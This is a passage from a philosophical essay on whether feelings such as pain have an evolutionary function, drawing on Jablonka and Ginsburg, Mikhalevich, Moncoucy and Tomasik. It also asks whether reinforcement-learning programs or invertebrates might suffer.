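Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, connect feeling with a much broader ability. They borrow their method from Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist who studied the origin of life. Gánti listed features that most scientists expect of a minimal living thing, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. He then looked for one ability that a system could have only if it had all of these features, and chose unlimited heredity, the ability to produce descendants that vary in an open-ended number of ways.

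Jablonka and Ginsburg list eight features of consciousness that most researchers accept. They include perceiving an object as a whole while still noticing its parts, paying attention, holding on to information over time, and distinguishing oneself from the rest of the world. They think unlimited associative learning, which gives an animal four abilities, requires all eight features.

1. It can learn about new combinations of features, for instance that a fruit is good if it is red, smooth and sweet-smelling, but not if it is merely red.
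2. It can change the value of what it has learned, so that the fruit counts as good in one place and bad in another.
3. It can learn even when there is a gap between a new signal and what follows it.
4. It can build on what it has learned, for example by learning that a certain bird call leads to the fruit.

The learner in the berry example could do almost none of this, since it kept one running estimate for one kind of berry. An animal with unlimited associative learning can adapt to a wide range of situations within its lifetime. Jablonka and Ginsburg think this kind of learning first appeared in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, and contributed to the rapid spread of new animal forms then. Animals that chose mates and prey by their appearance, and by how they felt about them, would have put new pressures on the species around them.

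Jablonka and Ginsburg hold that experience consists of the processes behind the eight features, just as life consists of certain chemical processes. The comparison is not entirely secure. Once we know that something feeds, grows, repairs itself and reproduces, there is little left to ask about whether it is alive, but many people would still want to know whether a robot with all eight features felt anything.

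Mikhalevich has a more specific objection. The brain organisation that unlimited associative learning requires closely resembles the one in global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once. Broadcasting is useful because it lets sight, memory and hunger all influence the same decision, but it isn't clear that it also makes the information felt. Feeling could be a by-product of broadcasting, and animals with unlimited associative learning would still behave the same way. Mikhalevich adds that without a theory of why unlimited associative learning should go with feeling, we have little reason to treat it as a reliable sign.

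### Can people learn without awareness?

If feeling does something that unfelt processing can't, people should fail at some task when the relevant feeling is missing. Moncoucy and colleagues think a series of experiments that Skora and colleagues published between 2021 and 2023 comes close to demonstrating this. The experiments tested instrumental learning, which is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. People had to learn how to respond to a stimulus based on its shape alone. The experiments indicated that even this simple learning requires awareness. In one study, changes in the heartbeat that reflect how people monitor their own performance also depended on awareness. The last study was a registered replication, meaning the researchers set out their plans before collecting data.

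Moncoucy and colleagues consider the results fairly decisive for humans, and use them to argue against Jablonka and Ginsburg, whose theory links consciousness only to learning about combinations of features. They suspect that people have to feel rewards to make full use of them in controlling complicated behaviour.

That conclusion goes beyond the experiments. Being unaware of a shape is different from not feeling a reward. Someone might see the shape clearly, learn that pressing a button earns a few pence, and feel no pleasure. The usual ways of keeping a shape out of awareness, such as flashing it briefly and covering it with another image, also weaken the signal that reaches the rest of the brain. This weaker signal may separately cause both the lack of awareness and the failure to learn.

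A more direct experiment would show people the shapes clearly but make the punishment too weak to feel. One shape would be followed by a pulse of heat just strong enough to excite the nerves that detect damage. If people came to avoid that shape, an unfelt punishment would be enough for at least some learning. If they never did, even when the heat excited many of these nerves, that would be much better evidence that punishments have to hurt. That result still might not apply to other species, because human learning may depend on awareness in ways that a sea slug's doesn't.

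### Feelings as goals

Moncoucy and colleagues also argue, without relying on these experiments, that feelings began as signals of what is good for an animal and then became goals in their own right. People run ultramarathons, jump off cliffs with parachutes and watch television all night because they want certain experiences, not because they want to stimulate the brain's opioid receptors, which most of them have never heard of. Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that we can't fully explain such behaviour without mentioning how it feels, so feelings can't be mere by-products.

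A critic might say that these activities bring hidden benefits, since a daring jump could impress a potential mate. Moncoucy and colleagues answer that the benefits may have come after people were already jumping for the thrill. Similarly, feathers may have kept animals warm before any of them could fly. This is a fair answer, but we would need evidence in each case about whether the thrill-seeking or the benefit came first.

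The bigger problem is that something can be a goal without having any effects. Explorers spent years searching the jungle for El Dorado, a city of gold that didn't exist, because they believed it did. Similarly, a record in a jumper's brain that jumping was rewarding might make her jump again, whether or not the thrill helped produce that record. To rule this out, Moncoucy and colleagues would have to show that the thrill did help produce it, which is the question they started with.

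Their argument does point to an awkward consequence of epiphenomenalism. People talk about their feelings, compare them and write books about them. If feelings have no effects, they cause none of this, and the cook with the burned hand would have said "that hurts" even if the burn hadn't hurt. Epiphenomenalists accept this, but it is hard to believe. That difficulty seems to me a better reason than James's coincidence for thinking that feelings have effects.

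Still, a feeling can affect behaviour without having evolved because of those effects. When people chase a thrill that does nothing for their survival, the feeling may be guiding them, but it isn't helping them to leave descendants. Moncoucy and colleagues partly accept this, describing consciousness as a runaway process that selection originally favoured and that then developed partly on its own. Thrill-seeking is much better evidence for this runaway development than for the claim that selection favoured feeling in the first place.

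### An evaluation that nobody feels

Mikhalevich thinks that many accounts of this kind explain the wrong thing. They give good reasons for animals to evaluate their situation as good or bad, and then assume that the same reasons explain why the evaluation feels like something. (She calls the evaluation "valence" whether or not anyone feels it.)

The assumption might be right. Mikhalevich discusses two views of the badness of pain distinguished by the philosopher Peter Carruthers. On the first, the badness is a quality of the experience itself, so there could be no badness without feeling, and evolution produced the feeling wherever it produced the badness. On the second, which Carruthers defends, the badness is the brain's rough estimate of how harmful something is, like an estimate of its size or loudness. Such an estimate could guide decisions and learning without anyone feeling it.

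Even if the first view is right, feeling may not be useful. Mikhalevich imagines that a quirk in how feathers develop makes all birds' feathers blue. Every wing would then be blue, but the blueness wouldn't help any bird fly. Feeling could accompany every evaluation in the same way and contribute nothing. To show that feeling does contribute, someone has to say what would go wrong if the evaluation happened without it.

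On the second view, evaluation and feeling might have a common cause in the brain, or they might contribute separately to the same decision. Feeling might also have started as a useless accompaniment and become useful once other parts of the brain came to depend on it. In that case, the epiphenomenalist would be right about the earlier period and James about the later one.

Evidence from people doesn't decide between the two views. Someone can be irritable all morning, snap at colleagues and realise only at lunch that they are in a bad mood. An unfelt evaluation may have affected their behaviour, or they may have felt bad all morning without recognising it.

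The fact that consciousness is remarkable doesn't show that it has a function. Biologists do infer that an organ has a function when it is complicated and takes a lot of resources. Eyes take a lot of energy to build and run, so they would probably disappear if they did nothing, as they have in many cave fish. But nobody has independent evidence that feeling takes any resources beyond those used by the brain activity it accompanies, and it may seem complicated mainly because we value it so highly. Mikhalevich recommends asking how consciousness evolved, which leaves room for by-products and accidents, instead of asking what it is for.

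### Programs that receive rewards and punishments

Artificial learners are useful in this debate because they have the signal, and hardly anyone thinks there is good evidence that they have the feeling. *Suffering due to self-needs* describes how a programmer can give a robot a stand-in for death by attaching a large negative reward to its destruction and smaller ones to any state close to destruction. The robot can then learn to stay well away from danger without ever being destroyed, roughly as an animal does through pain and fear.

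*Suffering due to self-needs* uses the word "suffering" for error signals of this sort, such as the one produced when a reward is smaller than the robot predicted. The word is harmless as a label for a calculation, but it isn't evidence that the robot minds the error. Moncoucy and colleagues think the robot doesn't, arguing that a simple learning program changes its behaviour in response to rewards but that they mean nothing to it beyond that.

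Tomasik is less sure. In his 2014 article on artificial learners, he argues that today's programs matter morally to a very small degree. His first reason is that their learning strikingly resembles reward learning in animal brains. If consciousness comes in degrees, a system with some of the relevant features may have a little of it. If it is all or nothing, we should still allow a small probability that such a program has it, because nobody knows what consciousness requires. In an earlier version on his website, Reducing Suffering, he encourages scientists to look for more humane ways to train these programs.

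Suppose that each program has a one in a million chance of feeling anything, and would feel a thousandth as much as a mouse if it did. A single program would then count for almost nothing, but a billion of them would together count for as much as one mouse. These figures are invented, and starting with a one in a trillion chance would make the total a million times smaller.

Anyone who accepts Tomasik's argument still has to work out which programs are badly off. Negative rewards aren't enough to show this, because adding a constant to every reward can make all of them positive without changing what the program does in a life of fixed length. So the argument gives a reason not to dismiss artificial learners completely, but little guidance about how to treat them.

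### Which creatures can suffer?

The idea that pain stands in for death can mislead people about which animals suffer. Even if evolution teaches through suffering, we can't infer that every animal that learns to avoid harm suffers, because the self-driving car learns to do so without suffering. We also can't conclude that insects don't suffer just because unfelt signals could explain everything they do. Such signals might also explain everything people do, and people certainly suffer.

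Whether sea slugs and their relatives feel anything depends heavily on which theory of feeling one accepts. Mikhalevich describes a circuit in these animals that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive, and helps them approach, avoid and remember it. The researchers Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt suspect that the circuit has too few nerve cells to produce feelings. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that evaluations become felt when an animal can learn to connect its own actions with good or bad results, and Mikhalevich thinks the slugs may pass that test. If badness is always felt, the size of the circuit doesn't matter, and the slugs suffer whenever it labels something as aversive. On that view even bacteria might feel something, because they also move towards some things and away from others. These writers all know the same facts about slugs, so observing more slug behaviour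 will not be enough to settle the disagreement.

Evidence about feelings is also easier to get from some animals than from others. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* notes that researchers have learned a great deal from squid, snails and insects about how animals detect injuries and become more sensitive after them. It recommends studying the emotional side of pain in mammals, because they seem to express such emotions much as we do. Apparent similarity to us is a reasonable basis for choosing which animals to study, but a poor one for deciding which to protect. Fitch and colleagues point out that judging animals this way has given mammals more protection than birds, and fish very little. Scientists also long underestimated birds' intelligence, partly because bird brains lack the layered cortex of mammals. They later found that a differently built part of the bird brain has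 similar functions.

The evolutionary idea suggests that if a fish feels anything when a hook goes through its lip, the feeling is probably bad. Fish are distant relatives of ours, injuries threaten them as they threaten us, and they try to get away. On James's view, selection would have matched the feeling to the harm. On the by-product view, a similar protective brain state would probably bring a similar feeling. The conclusion is less certain for an octopus or a bee, whose brains evolved largely separately from ours, and even less certain for a program that nobody built to resemble an animal. We would need separate evidence to establish whether the fish feels anything at all.

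It also doesn't matter morally whether the pain has a function. Mikhalevich thinks it is a mistake to worry that consciousness would be less important if it turned out to be a by-product. A headache that protects nothing is no easier to bear. If a fish suffers on the hook, that is a reason to kill it quickly or leave it in the water, whether the pain helped its ancestors survive or only accompanied something else that did.
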